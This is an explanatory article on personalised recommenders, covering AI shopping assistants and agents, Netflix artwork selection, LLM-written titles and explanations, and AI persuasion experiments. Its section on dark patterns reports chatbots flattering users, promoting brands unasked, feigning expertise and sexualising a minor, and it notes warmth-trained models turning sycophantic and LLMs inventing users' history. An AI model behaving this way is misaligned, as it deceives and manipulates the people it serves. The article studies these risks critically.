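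A site can combine the two by suggesting a setting and letting the user decide, roughly as Airbnb and momondo do with their suggested filters. A user can ignore a suggested "quiet" filter, but if the site applies it automatically, they may not realise that the other hotels exist.

### Which questions to ask

A conversational recommender can ask people what they want instead of inferring it from their clicks. It can use their profile and their answers so far to choose the next question and decide when to stop. Questions can narrow a catalogue quickly. If each answer rules out half of the remaining items, ten answers reduce 1,024 hotels to one.

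That speed makes the choice of questions important. The assistant in the Porto example asked Paul to choose between a central hotel and a quiet room, without mentioning price. If it filters the hotels by his answer, it may remove one he would have picked for its low price. Good questions would start with whatever matters most to Paul and let him say that neither option matters much.

How a platform earns money may affect how much its recommender system asks users. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) summarises several recent models of this. In one, by Kumar and colleagues, a platform that aims to maximise purchases may prefer to ask little, while one that earns commission may prefer to ask more, because detailed questioning leads sellers to raise prices. Shoppers get products that suit them better, but the higher prices can cancel out the benefit. In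 another model, by Cao and Hu, deeper questioning can replace a longer list of recommendations. The user then has less to read, but also fewer alternatives if the system has misunderstood an answer.

### Who makes the final choice

An assistant can present a few products and let the shopper choose, or it can choose one and ask for approval. Guo and colleagues call these assistance and delegation. Amazon's Rufus, for example, answers questions and recommends alternatives, while Meta's Muse can also make a purchase with the shopper's approval.

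Their paper uses a mathematical model to compare an AI assistant with an AI agent. The model has three products, of high, middle and low quality, and a shopping site that carries two of them. Without AI, shoppers see only those two. The AI can find all three and has exact information on how much each shopper would pay for quality. It ranks the products by their real value to the shopper minus their price, and the site's earnings don't affect the ranking. The assistant shows the shopper the top two products, while the agent picks the top one.

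The difficulty comes from how people compare things. In the model, shoppers pay too much attention to whichever feature stands out. When two products differ more in price than in quality, proportionally speaking, the shopper gives price its full weight but multiplies quality by a number $\delta$ between 0.5 and 1. Someone comparing product $A$ with a cheaper product $j$ then buys $A$ only if

$$p_A - p_j \le \delta\,\theta\,(q_A - q_j),$$

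where $p$ is price, $q$ is quality and $\theta$ is the amount that the shopper would pay for each unit of quality. The right-hand side is the extra value of $A$, marked down by $\delta$.

Suppose Nora is buying headphones and her $\delta$ is 0.7. Her real gain from a pair is what it is worth to her minus its price. The figures in the following table are invented.

| Headphones | Worth to Nora | Price without the assistant | Real gain | Price with the assistant | Real gain |
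|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | €100 | €65 | €35 | €62 | €38 |
| Middle | €70 | Not on the site | – | €40 | €30 |
| Basic | €40 | €24 | €16 | €22 | €18 |

Without the assistant, Nora compares the top pair with the basic one. The top pair costs €41 more and is worth €60 more to her, but she marks that extra value down to €42. This is just above the price difference, so she buys the top pair and gains €35.

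The assistant finds the middle pair on another site, and the extra competition lowers the other two prices. It correctly ranks the top pair first and the middle pair second, and shows Nora both. The top pair now costs €22 more than the middle pair and is worth €30 more to her, but she marks that €30 down to €21. She therefore buys the middle pair and gains €30, which is €5 less than before. The top pair, which she used to buy, is still available at a lower price and would now give her a gain of €38.

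Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox and show that it can arise at the prices competing sellers would set. Nora would have made a better purchase from a worse shortlist. If the assistant had shown her the top and basic pairs, the price difference would have been €40 and she would have bought the top pair. An assistant could plan its shortlists this way, which the paper leaves for future work. It would then be choosing Nora's alternatives to steer her, although for her own benefit.

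Delegation seems to solve the problem if prices stay as they are in the last columns, because an agent would pick the top pair. But sellers would change their prices. Shoppers who undervalue quality are reluctant to pay for it, which keeps prices down. Sellers can charge more when an agent chooses, because it values quality in full.

The paradox arises when the middle product sells to both richer and poorer shoppers. In the paper's formulas, prices under the assistant are then exactly $\delta$ times the prices under the agent. Everyone buys the same product in both cases but pays more when the agent chooses. With $\delta$ at 0.7, the agent's prices are about 43% higher. If the prices in the table rose by that much, the three pairs would cost about €89, €57 and €31. The agent would correctly choose the middle pair for Nora, but her gain would be only €13.

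Despite these losses, AI can leave shoppers as a group better off. When the site carries the high- and low-quality products, as in Nora's case, the assistant raises consumers' total gain in every equilibrium the paper describes, while the site earns less. An agent raises consumers' total gain only if the middle product is good enough. If the site can choose both the kind of AI and which products to carry, it earns at least as much from an agent as from an assistant, wherever the paper's results allow a comparison. A site's preference for delegation is therefore poor evidence that delegation is better for its customers.

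The model uses no data from real shoppers and assumes three products, no production costs and an AI that never mistakes anyone's preferences. People may also approve an agent's choice less carefully than the model assumes. Whether or not these assumptions hold, a recommender can rank products correctly and still lead someone to a worse purchase, so a test has to measure what people buy and what they pay.

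### Tone and persona

A chatbot can adapt its warmth, its confidence, how readily it agrees and the role it plays. It does this mostly using what people reveal in the conversation about their mood, opinions and level of knowledge. A beginner may want simple words and some encouragement, while an expert may want a short answer. But the same adjustments can make advice more persuasive without improving it.

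Jesse and Jannach's survey includes the "messenger effect", in which the apparent source of a message changes how people receive it. They suggest that an avatar could make a recommender's other nudges more effective. Chiam and colleagues write that health nudges have to seem to come from a human expert. Staff wrote the templates in their system, but a recipient could easily think a person had also looked at their step count and decided to get in touch.

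A "dark pattern" is a design, such as a hidden button for cancelling a subscription, that tricks or pressures people into doing something they might not otherwise do. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied dark patterns in conversations with language models. They drew on earlier research and 482 reported incidents to define 11 patterns, including flattery, needlessly long replies, pretended expertise and unrequested promotion of brands. A pattern can count as dark even if nobody intended it, because training a model to please people can also teach it to flatter them.

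The researchers interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each read 11 short scenarios, each with two replies, one containing a dark pattern and one neutral. In the scenario about brands, the user asks what colour of light helps with sleep. Both replies recommend warm colours, but one adds a list of lamps to buy, with prices. Participants said whether either reply felt manipulative, which they preferred and why.

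Most participants noticed the most blatant patterns. Of the 34, 31 recognised the brand promotion, 31 recognised a scenario in which a chatbot became sexual with a 14-year-old, and 29 recognised the pretended expertise. Only 19 objected to the needlessly long reply and 17 to the flattery, since many took the length for thoroughness and the flattery for good manners. Some also trusted the chatbot more than their own judgement.

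Across all the scenarios, Shi and colleagues found that participants recognised the manipulative pattern in 310 of 374 cases, and still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of those 310. Only one of the 31 people who recognised the brand promotion preferred it, compared with eight of 25 for flattery. One participant described flattery as manipulation, "just not in a bad way". The most accepted pattern was using material from undisclosed sources, such as by summarising an article behind a paywall, which ten of 19 preferred. This gives the user something useful and mainly harms the publisher.

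The paper's recognition counts are not fully consistent. Flattery has 17 recognitions in one part and 25 in another, and the reported average of 7.5 patterns per person implies about 255 recognitions in total, not 310. The interviewers explained each pattern to people who had missed it, so the higher figures may include people who agreed only after the explanation. The ranking of the patterns is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

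Recognition in everyday use is likely to be lower than either total, because the participants saw a neutral reply beside the manipulative one and an interviewer asked whether anything felt manipulative. Someone chatting at home has neither. Experiments with sponsored shopping assistants better show what people notice when they are busy choosing a product. The scenarios were also fixed texts, so the study couldn't test a chatbot that learns over several weeks which kind of praise a particular person enjoys.

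Making a chatbot more pleasant can also make its answers worse. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training language models to be warmer made them more likely to agree with users and less reliable, especially when users said they were feeling vulnerable. A system that learned its tone from user ratings might well develop the same problems, because people often rate agreement highly. One participant in the interviews found a chatbot's praise for a user who stopped their medication heart-warming, but felt deceived after reading the neutral reply, which advised talking to a doctor.

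## Personalising the recommended content, from images to generated text

People often look only at a hotel's photograph, a film's poster or a product's title before they click. After a recommender chooses which items to show a person, it can also choose among existing depictions of each item. For example, it can show Nora a hotel's pool and show Paul a desk in the same hotel. Some companies have recently started to generate new depictions for a particular person or group.

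When a system generates depictions of items, there may be no person checking them before users see them. If designers make six posters for a film, someone has looked at each one before any viewer does, but nobody may have read a title that a language model wrote for one customer. Some systems generate the item itself, so there is no separate item for the depiction to misrepresent. Deldjoo and colleagues describe one such system, GeneRec, which can make short videos to suit a user's instructions.

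### How Netflix chooses an image

Netflix keeps several images for each film or series and picks one for each member. Basilico (2018), in *Artwork Personalization at Netflix*, describes this choice as a contextual bandit problem. Creative staff supply the images, and the system learns which one to show to whom. A simple measure of success is the "take fraction", the share of showings that lead to a play.

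Netflix's older models knew each image only by an identification number, so they could learn nothing about a new image until people had responded to it. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, describe how the company dealt with this. A model called CLIP turns each image into a list of 768 numbers that represents what it shows, and similar images get similar numbers. One network combines this list with the image's own record to produce a vector $h_a$, and another turns the member's profile into a vector $h_x$. The score for showing image $a$ to member $x$ is

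$$s(x, a) = h_x^\top h_a,$$

and the member gets the image with the highest score. If someone has often responded to artwork featuring a particular actor, the system can pick a picture of that actor for a film released today.

The system picks personalised images once a day rather than when a page loads, and only for the 500 or so titles each profile is most likely to see. For other titles, members get the image that does best across the whole audience. On the search page, an image's score also counts how well it matches the words the person typed. In an online test, this addition raised the playthrough rate on that page by 0.36%.

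### Measuring what the image does

Basilico points out that someone may play a film because of the recommendation, the artwork or both. Netflix can't tell which from its ordinary records, because its system showed each image mostly to the people it predicted would like it. Netflix therefore picks images at random, with known probabilities, for a small share of its audience.

These records let the company estimate how a new selection rule would have done without running it. The estimate uses only the showings where the random draw happened to match the new rule's choice, and divides each result by the probability of that draw:

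$$\hat{R}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_i) = a_i]\, r_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $\pi(x_i)$ is the image the new rule would choose for person $i$, $a_i$ is the image they saw, $p_i$ is the probability of showing it, and $r_i$ is 1 if they played the title and 0 if not.

In an invented example, the random system shows a film's romantic poster 80% of the time and its car-chase poster 20% of the time. A new rule would show the car-chase poster to action fans and the romantic poster to everyone else. Of 100 action fans, 20 see the car-chase poster and 4 of them play the film. Of 100 other people, 80 see the romantic poster and 12 of them play it. A plain count gives 16 plays from the 100 showings that match the new rule, or 16%. Action fans are half the audience but made up only a fifth of those showings. The weighted estimate is $(4/0.2 + 12/0.8)/200 = 17.5\%$, which is the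 play rate the new rule would achieve if it chose everyone's poster.

Kong and colleagues used this method to test two changes, then tested them online for at least four weeks. One change added the CLIP description of each image. The other replaced five models, one for each artwork format, with a single model trained on all five formats. The table gives the offline result for the "short panel", the format that gained most, and the online effect on Netflix's main measure of how well members discover things to watch.

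| Version | Offline, short panel | Online, discovery measure |
|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions only | +1.065% | −0.0265% (not significant) |
| Single model only | +2.243% | +0.0236% (not significant) |
| Both | +5.691% | +0.127% |

The two columns measure different things, and the offline gains for the other four formats were much smaller. Still, part of the gap probably arises because titles compete for attention, as Basilico noticed in 2018. When a better poster wins one film a play, another film on the same page may lose one. The offline estimate includes the first film's gain but not the second film's loss.

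Netflix ran another test while redesigning its television home screen, keeping a small control group on the old models for a month. The new system raised viewing time by 0.184%. Kong and colleagues extrapolate this to about 350 million extra hours a year, which is probably too high because the new system's advantage was unusually large that month. The redesign had just made the short panel the main format, and the old models had little data on it.

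None of these figures measures the full effect of personalised artwork, because the control groups also saw personalised artwork, chosen by the older models. Basilico reports that the original system succeeded in an online test and helped lesser-known titles most, but gives no effect size. The greater benefit for lesser-known titles makes sense, since people learn more from a picture when they have never heard of the film.

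### When the poster misleads

In October 2018, Netflix subscriber Stacia L. Brown posted an image that the service had used to promote the film *Like Father* to her. The image showed two Black actors, Leonard Ouzts and Blaire Brooks, but not the film's stars, Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer (The Drum, 2018). Brown estimated that Ouzts and Brooks had ten minutes on screen and twenty lines between them. In *Netflix angers black subscribers with targeted posters*, Shepherd (2018) reported that some subscribers saw a poster for *Love Actually* featuring Chiwetel Ejiofor, who has only a minor role in the film.

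Other Black subscribers made similar complaints, and Netflix denied targeting people by race. In a statement to NewsOne, it said that it didn't ask members for their race, gender or ethnicity, and that it used only their viewing history.

Even if that is true, the system could still have produced the posters Brown saw. In a talk a few weeks later, Basilico listed preferences for cast members as one reason to personalise artwork. Someone who watches many films with Black leads may therefore get pictures of Black actors, whatever their own race. Viewing habits differ on average between groups, so the posters would too. The complaints rest on individual screenshots, so they don't show how often this happened.

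Both actors shown in the *Like Father* image are in the film, but the image was misleading because people expect the faces on a poster to belong to the leads. Approving every image in advance doesn't prevent this. A picture of two supporting actors may be fair as one of several posters around a city, but it gives a false impression when it is the only one a person sees.

A system that counts plays would record the *Like Father* poster as a success if Brown pressed play. In his talk, Basilico lists avoiding clickbait as a challenge and treats abandoning or not enjoying a title as a bad outcome. Netflix's newer system weights each type of response by its estimated value for long-term satisfaction. This should penalise posters that lead people to start a film and give up after ten minutes, but it is less likely to catch a poster if the viewer finishes the film disappointed.

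### Titles and descriptions written for the reader

Amazon announced in 2024 that it would use a language model to edit product titles for individual customers, based on their searches, browsing and purchases. If someone who regularly looks for gluten-free food searches for cereal, the model moves "gluten-free" to a prominent place in the title, even if the seller put it at the end. A second language model checks the result and flags titles that are "too generic" or leave out features that matter to that customer.

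This is useful for someone with coeliac disease, but space in a title is limited, so moving one detail forward pushes another back. A title that leads with "gluten-free" might no longer mention that the box is half the usual size. Every fact in the title can be correct while it leaves out the one that would have changed the customer's mind. Amazon says the second model helps customers see accurate information, but the check it describes is mainly for relevance.

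Some generated text on shopping sites is not personalised. For example, the short summaries that Amazon places above customer reviews are based only on the reviews, not on information about the reader.

Generating text for each person is also expensive and slow. *HLLM-Creator* (2025) describes a system that writes titles for search advertisements in advance, because a language model takes too long to write them while a user waits. The system sorts users into 256 groups and writes titles for each group instead of each person. With a million users, the groups would average about 3,900 people. The new titles compete with the existing ones, so a user sees a personalised title only if the selection system predicts that it will do better.

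*Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (2025) describes a one-week randomised trial at the online marketplace Mercari with people who had recently stopped opening the app. Each email already contained items chosen for its recipient, and a language model wrote a title based on those items, so the title was personalised indirectly. The control group got the usual titles, which may have grown stale. A third group with new but general titles would be needed to separate the effect of tailoring from that of novelty.

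Better text can lead shoppers to add more products to their baskets, even when it isn't tailored to them. *CARTS* (2025) reports a test on a shopping site in which generated titles for groups of recommended products raised clicks by 0.8% and additions to the basket by 6.28%, compared with an older model's titles. The titles summarise the products in each group, so the gain seems to come mostly from describing the products better.

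### Does tailored text persuade people more?

Psychologists and political scientists have tested tailored text more directly than shops have. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) summarises a review by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, which finds that messages AI writes for an individual generally do better than generic ones. But the largest political experiments found little or no gain from tailoring.

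*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. ChatGPT wrote messages to suit traits such as personality, political ideology and moral values. Some messages advertised consumer products, and others sought support for climate action. Messages that matched a participant's traits were significantly more influential than those that didn't. However, the studies relied heavily on participants' own judgements of how persuasive a message was, and people can find an advertisement appealing without buying anything.

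*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured how people's opinions changed after they debated a social or political question online, against either another person or GPT-4. The 900 participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

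When GPT-4 had personal information about the people it debated, their odds of greater agreement with its side were 81.2% higher (95% confidence interval: 26.0% to 160.7%) than when they debated a human without that information. In debates where the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

The 81.2% combines the effects of replacing a person with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the personal information, though people often quote it as the effect of personalisation alone. Without that information, GPT-4's advantage over human opponents was smaller and not statistically significant. This suggests that personalisation helped, but the two results could differ in significance without differing significantly from each other. Human opponents gained no significant advantage from the same information.

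*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared tailored and untailored messages on four political issues in an experiment with 8,587 participants. GPT-4 wrote each message in real time, sometimes using the participant's demographic and political details. Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points on average and untailored ones by 6.20 points, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.226$). Varying the number and type of personal details also made no clear difference.

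*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, studied conversations between nearly 77,000 participants and 19 language models on 707 political issues. Personalisation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

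Tailoring a well-written political message to a few facts about the reader therefore probably makes it little more persuasive. The two large experiments are more convincing on this point than the debate study because they compare the same kind of AI message with and without tailoring and have many more participants. They do not rule out larger gains from richer data. Teeny thinks demographic details may be too broad to be very useful and expects more from data on people's values and behaviour. He also warns that too much personalisation can backfire if people find it creepy.

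These results only partly apply to products and films. In a political experiment, everyone reads about the same policy, and tailoring changes only the argument for it. In a shop, tailoring can give people information they need, such as which cereal is gluten-free. A tailored title could therefore help people choose, even if tailored arguments rarely change votes. People also tend to hold political views more firmly than preferences between two unfamiliar films, so a small influence could matter more when they choose a film.

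Other differences make a large effect less likely. Participants in an experiment read the whole message, while shoppers may glance at a title and then compare prices and reviews. The political studies also measured opinions soon after the message, whereas a purchase costs money. The political effect sizes therefore can't serve as estimates for shopping. Tests of tailored reasons for recommendations, and the 2026 shopping experiments by Salvi and colleagues, are closer to the choices that recommender users make.

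### Glossiness

Platforms can use knowledge of what appeals to people to decide which products to promote, as well as to tailor the wording. Netflix can partly predict the appeal of its video previews before anyone watches them. Kong and colleagues tested a simple model that predicted which of each title's candidate previews would be most popular, using only their content. It was right 25.9 percentage points more often than chance.

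*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to examine when this kind of knowledge helps customers and when it harms them. In the model, each product is either good or bad, and some bad products are "glossy", meaning that they have features that hide their faults for a while. One example is mobile games that attract players with sophisticated graphics and easy early wins, then earn money from in-game purchases.

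The platform offers one product at a time, and the customer keeps using it until she gets bad news about it. Good products never produce bad news. A bad product without gloss produces it at rate $\gamma$. A glossy product produces none until its gloss wears off, which happens at rate $\rho$, so a low $\rho$ means long-lasting gloss. The customer knows that glossy products exist, and that a bad product has a probability $\lambda$ of starting out glossy. If she begins with a belief $\mu_0$ that a product is good and hears nothing bad by time $t$, her belief rises to

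$$\mu_t = \frac{\mu_0}{\mu_0 + (1 - \mu_0) S_t},$$

where $S_t$ is the chance that a bad product would have produced no bad news by then. The earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023), in *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, gives a solution equivalent to

$$S_t = \frac{\lambda\gamma e^{-\rho t} + \left((1 - \lambda)\gamma - \rho\right)e^{-\gamma t}}{\gamma - \rho}.$$

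The platform charges what she believes the product is worth. If the platform knows no more than she does, she breaks even on average. Data from similar customers then lets the platform see which products are glossy for her. She doesn't realise it knows this, so she learns nothing from what it chooses to offer.

### Why the duration of gloss matters

In this invented example, a platform sells Nora monthly subscriptions to language apps. A good app is worth €10 a month to her, and a bad one is worth nothing. Of every 100 apps, 50 are good, 25 are bad and glossy, and 25 are bad and not glossy. Nora takes a month on average to find out that a bad app that isn't glossy is bad. All the apps look equally promising to her, so she will pay €5 for the first month of any of them.

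The platform has two apps. It can detect that one is glossy, and therefore bad. The other isn't glossy, so it has a two-in-three chance of being good (50 out of 75). The table shows what happens after three months in two extreme cases.

| After three months | Gloss never fades | Gloss fades at once |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no bad news about the glossy app | 100% | 5% |
| Chance of no bad news about the other app | 68% | 68% |
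| Monthly price if there is no bad news | €6.56 | €9.53 |

If gloss never fades, the platform earns more by offering the glossy app. Nora never gets bad news, so she grows more confident and pays more each month for a worthless app. The price rises more slowly than in the other case because she knows that some bad apps have hidden faults, so the lack of bad news reassures her less.

If gloss fades at once, she would probably leave the glossy app within weeks, so the platform offers her the other one. She pays €5 at first for an app worth €6.67 on average, and the platform's knowledge now benefits both her and the platform.

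Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds more generally. When gloss fades quickly enough, the platform's extra information raises both its profits and the customer's expected gain. When gloss lasts long enough, profits still rise but the customer's expected gain falls. The platform may then offer her a glossy product instead of one she rates somewhat higher.

### Why more products can make things worse

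A larger catalogue normally gives people a better chance of finding something good, but it also helps the platform find something glossy. The next table shows how likely Nora is to end up with a good app if she keeps trying new ones after bad news, using the same invented figures and assuming the gloss never fades.

| Apps available | Platform can't see gloss | Platform can see gloss |
|---|---|---|
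| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 50% |
| 3 | 66% | 41% |
| 5 | 67% | 24% |
| 10 | 67% | 6% |

When the platform can't detect gloss, extra apps help Nora a little, because she can move on from one that turns out badly. When it can, it offers her a glossy app whenever there is one, and she never finds out. She gets a good app only if none of the $n$ apps is glossy and at least one is good, which has probability $0.75^n - 0.25^n$. With ten apps, there is a 94% chance that at least one is glossy.

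The general result holds only if gloss lasts a long time, the products look about equally promising at the start, and there are already enough of them. If one app looked much better than the rest, Nora would pay far more for it, and the platform might offer it even without gloss.

The harm also depends on Nora not realising what the platform knows. If she did, she could treat any offer other than the most promising-looking product as a sign of manipulation. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this is one possible equilibrium, in which the platform couldn't exploit its knowledge. But real customers would struggle to apply this rule, because they rarely see which products the platform passed over.

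The model contains no data on real customers, and Acemoglu and colleagues call for studies that measure how common this kind of manipulation is. They also leave competition between platforms for later work. Competition might protect customers, or rival platforms might all promote glossy products. The pricing assumption doesn't fit every business. Netflix, for example, charges a subscription, so it can't raise the price of one film as a viewer grows keener on it.

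In the model, gloss belongs to the product, and the platform only chooses which products to offer. A recommender that personalises depictions could also create gloss for a particular person. The harm would again depend on how soon that person finds out what the product is really like. A viewer can discover within half an hour that the actor on the poster has a minor role, but someone who buys a food supplement because of a well-chosen title may take it for years without learning whether it works.

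## How explanations are produced and when they misstate the reason

An explanation can be wrong about why the recommender chose an item as well as about the item itself, whereas a photograph or title only describes the item. Many sites choose items with one program and write the explanations with another, so an explanation can easily give the wrong reason, and users will find the mistake hard to notice.

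### Seven aims

Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff distinguish seven aims an explanation can serve. The descriptions in this table follow a lecture by Tintarev (2023), and the examples are invented.

| Aim | What the explanation should do | Example for the Old Town hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | "We compare your bookings with other people's" |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | "You like small hotels. Not true? Change this" |
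| Trust | Make users more confident in the system | "We know little about your taste yet, so this is a guess" |
| Effectiveness | Help users choose well | "Central, but noisy at night" |
| Persuasiveness | Get users to try or buy | "Nine in ten guests loved it" |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | "€20 more than the Garden, but central" |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use | Any of these lines, in plain and friendly words |

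If Nora sleeps badly in noisy rooms, the line about nine in ten guests may persuade her to book a hotel she will regret, while the line about noise would lead her to choose the Garden. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* warns that the aims of explanations can be incompatible, so anyone testing an explanation has to say which aim they are measuring.

Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes, in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*, describe an experiment by Gedikli and colleagues that measured such conflicts. Each of its 105 participants saw one of ten types of explanation for recommended films, without the films' details, and rated how much they would like to watch each film. They then rated the same films with full details and a trailer, without knowing that these were the same films. The measure was the difference between the two ratings:

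$$d = r_{\text{explanation}} - r_{\text{informed}}.$$

A difference near zero means the explanation gave people an accurate idea of the film, and a positive difference means it oversold the film. Explanations that stated only how many other users had given the film four stars or more oversold it the most. Clouds of keywords about a film's content were among the most accurate explanations, but people took significantly longer to use them. The informed rating is only an estimate of what people would think after watching the film, because a trailer is an advertisement.

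Researchers have paid little attention to some aims of explanations. Jannach and colleagues report that, in a review of over 200 papers on explanations, only seven focused on letting users correct the system.

### Reading the reason off the recommender

In the simplest case, the explanation comes from the same steps that chose the item. Early rule-based advice programs could record which rules had applied. A recommender that looks for people with tastes similar to the user's can show how those people rated a film.

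Some newer recommenders follow paths through a knowledge graph, a network of facts linking users, films, genres and actors. In an example from *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), the path runs from a user to *Interstellar*, which the user has watched, then to the drama genre, then to the film *Dark Water*. The system can turn this path into a sentence without adding facts that aren't in the path.

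The sentence would still not mention that the recommender picked this film, out of many dramas, because it had learned to give this path a high probability. Other paths may also connect the user to *Dark Water*, for example through an actor. A designer with room for one line must pick one path, and the most interesting one may not be the one that mattered most to the recommendation.

### Fitting a reason to an opaque model

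Most large recommenders don't work in steps that a person could read. A common method, matrix factorisation, represents every user and item as a list of numbers that have no assigned meaning. A separate program therefore has to look for a reason after the recommender has selected an item.

One way to explain a recommendation is to divide the item's score among the facts that went into it. SHAP is a widely used method for this. Another way is to find a counterfactual, a change to the input that would have changed the result, such as removing *Interstellar* from the user's history. A site can also generate explanations without using the recommender. Jannach and colleagues describe systems that search sales data for patterns such as "customers who bought this also bought that" and attach a pattern to any recommendation it fits, even if the recommender chose the item in another way. This kind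 of explanation is called a justification, because it argues for the item without describing how the system chose it.

These methods often disagree about the same decision. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou ran several programs that look for counterfactuals on the case of a person whom a model had refused credit. One program found that changing only the applicant's bank account entry would have reversed the decision. Another changed every entry in the record, including the applicant's sex. Goethals and colleagues point out that a complex model generally has no single true reason to check these explanations against.

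Even one method can give different answers with different settings. In a model that simply adds up its inputs, SHAP gives input $j$ a contribution of

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of the input, $x_j$ is its value for this item, and $\bar{x}_j$ is its average in some comparison data. Imagine a travel site that takes one point off a hotel's score for every €10 of its price. The Garden costs €120. If the comparison data are the hotels available in Porto that night, with an average price of €160, the price contributes +4 points. If they are all the hotels Nora has looked at this year, with an average of €100, it contributes −2. Suppose that the Garden's guest reviews contribute +3 in both cases. The main reason for the recommendation is then the low price in one calculation and the good reviews in the other, although neither contains a mistake.

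### Asking a language model to write it

A language model can write an explanation from anything in its prompt, such as the item's description, the user's profile, SHAP output, and instructions about tone. The explanation is much more likely to reflect the recommender's reasons if the prompt contains them.

In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) describe a system that explains its recommendations. A language model reads customer reviews and extracts what each user wants and what each item offers. A separate model uses this information to predict whether the user will like the item, and SHAP identifies the facts that most influenced the prediction. The language model then turns these facts into a sentence. Because the system picks facts by the size of their influence, whether they count for or against the item, the sentence can mention a drawback. A shop could easily keep only the favourable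 facts, which would leave out the drawbacks without making any sentence false.

*From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a language model to summarise counterfactuals in ordinary language. The summaries stayed close to the counterfactuals, but their quality depended on both the language model and the program that found the counterfactuals.

Many earlier systems learned to write explanations by imitating customer reviews. Sani and colleagues object that a review gives a customer's opinion, not the recommender's reason. They quote a supposed explanation that one such system produced for the review site Yelp: "we ordered the drunken noodles and pad thai".

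Wardatzky and colleagues asked a language model to explain film recommendations, using 18 prompts that contained different information. When the prompt contained both the path through the knowledge graph and the user's viewing history, the model used only the path. When the prompt contained nothing about the user's tastes, the model invented films the user had watched or a genre they liked. Two other models did the same. A commercial system could easily lack information about a user's tastes, because new customers have no history.

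The profile may also contain invented details. *EchoTrace* (2026) compared the personal details a language model generated for users of a film dataset with the recorded ones. The error rate ranged from 25.35% for gender to 93.16% for occupation. Occupation is hard to guess from film preferences, but an explanation based on the profile could present the guess as fact.

Some designers try to make explanations match the real reason for a recommendation by making the text part of the decision. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) warns that an explanation written after the recommendation may merely rationalise it. Its own system therefore uses the same written guidelines to choose items and to explain them. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes other systems that use language in this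 way. This should make explanations more faithful, although other information in the prompt can still affect the choice without appearing in the explanation.

### Factuality and faithfulness

*Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) sets two requirements for a truthful explanation. The explanation's claims about the item and the user must be true (factuality), and it must reflect the process that produced the recommendation (faithfulness).

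In their main example, a system recommends *The Bourne Identity* because people who liked the James Bond and *Mission: Impossible* films also liked it. The explanation given is that the system chose it because it is an action film about a spy, like others the user enjoys. These facts are correct, but the explanation is unfaithful because the system used other people's tastes, not the film's genre. In another example, a system does compare the content of films, but gives a fan of *Casino Royale* the factually incorrect explanation that *The Bourne Identity* is "also in Paris".

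Someone who enjoys a recommended film may not care how the system found it. Whether an explanation gives the real reason matters more when people want to change their recommendations. A user who is tired of spy films might turn down "spy films" in the settings, which would do nothing if the system bases its recommendations only on what similar people watch.

A justification need not mislead users. "This is a spy film, like two you enjoyed" describes the film and the user's tastes without explaining how the recommender chose it. Putting "we recommend this because" in front makes it unfaithful if the recommender chose the film for another reason.

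An explanation can also be faithful but false, if the recommender relied on a mistake. The next table gives invented examples of all four combinations. In each case, the system recommended the Old Town to Nora because people with similar bookings had chosen it. One booking in her profile is a hotel in Seville that she booked for her mother.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "People who have booked the same hotels as you chose the Old Town" | "People who, like you, have stayed in Seville chose the Old Town" |
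| **Unfaithful** | "We chose the Old Town because it is central" | "We chose the Old Town because it is quiet" |

Maes and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation can leave out inessential details, but it isn't always obvious which details are essential. Suppose the site gives the Garden 75 points and the Old Town 70 for how well they suit Nora, then adds 10 points to the Old Town because it pays a higher commission. The Old Town comes first with 80 points, and the explanation Nora sees is that it matches her taste. That is true and accounts for 70 of the points, but it doesn't explain why the Old Town beat the Garden, which would have come first without the commission.

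### Where the provider's interest enters

Maes and colleagues note that the owners of a system, its developers and the sellers on it may all have reasons to persuade users. According to Goethals and colleagues, providers may slant explanations to increase profit, avoid liability or promote their own beliefs. They can do this without changing the recommender by switching to another explanation method, changing the settings of the current one or, if the method involves chance, rerunning it until it produces a convenient explanation. Each explanation is still technically correct, and the user cannot know that there were others.

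In the SHAP example, the site could use whichever comparison data made the Garden look cheap. It could also oversell without intending to. If a team tries several kinds of explanation and keeps the one that leads to the most bookings, it will tend to pick one that oversells. Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that having several explanations to choose from can also help users if the provider wants the same thing as the user.

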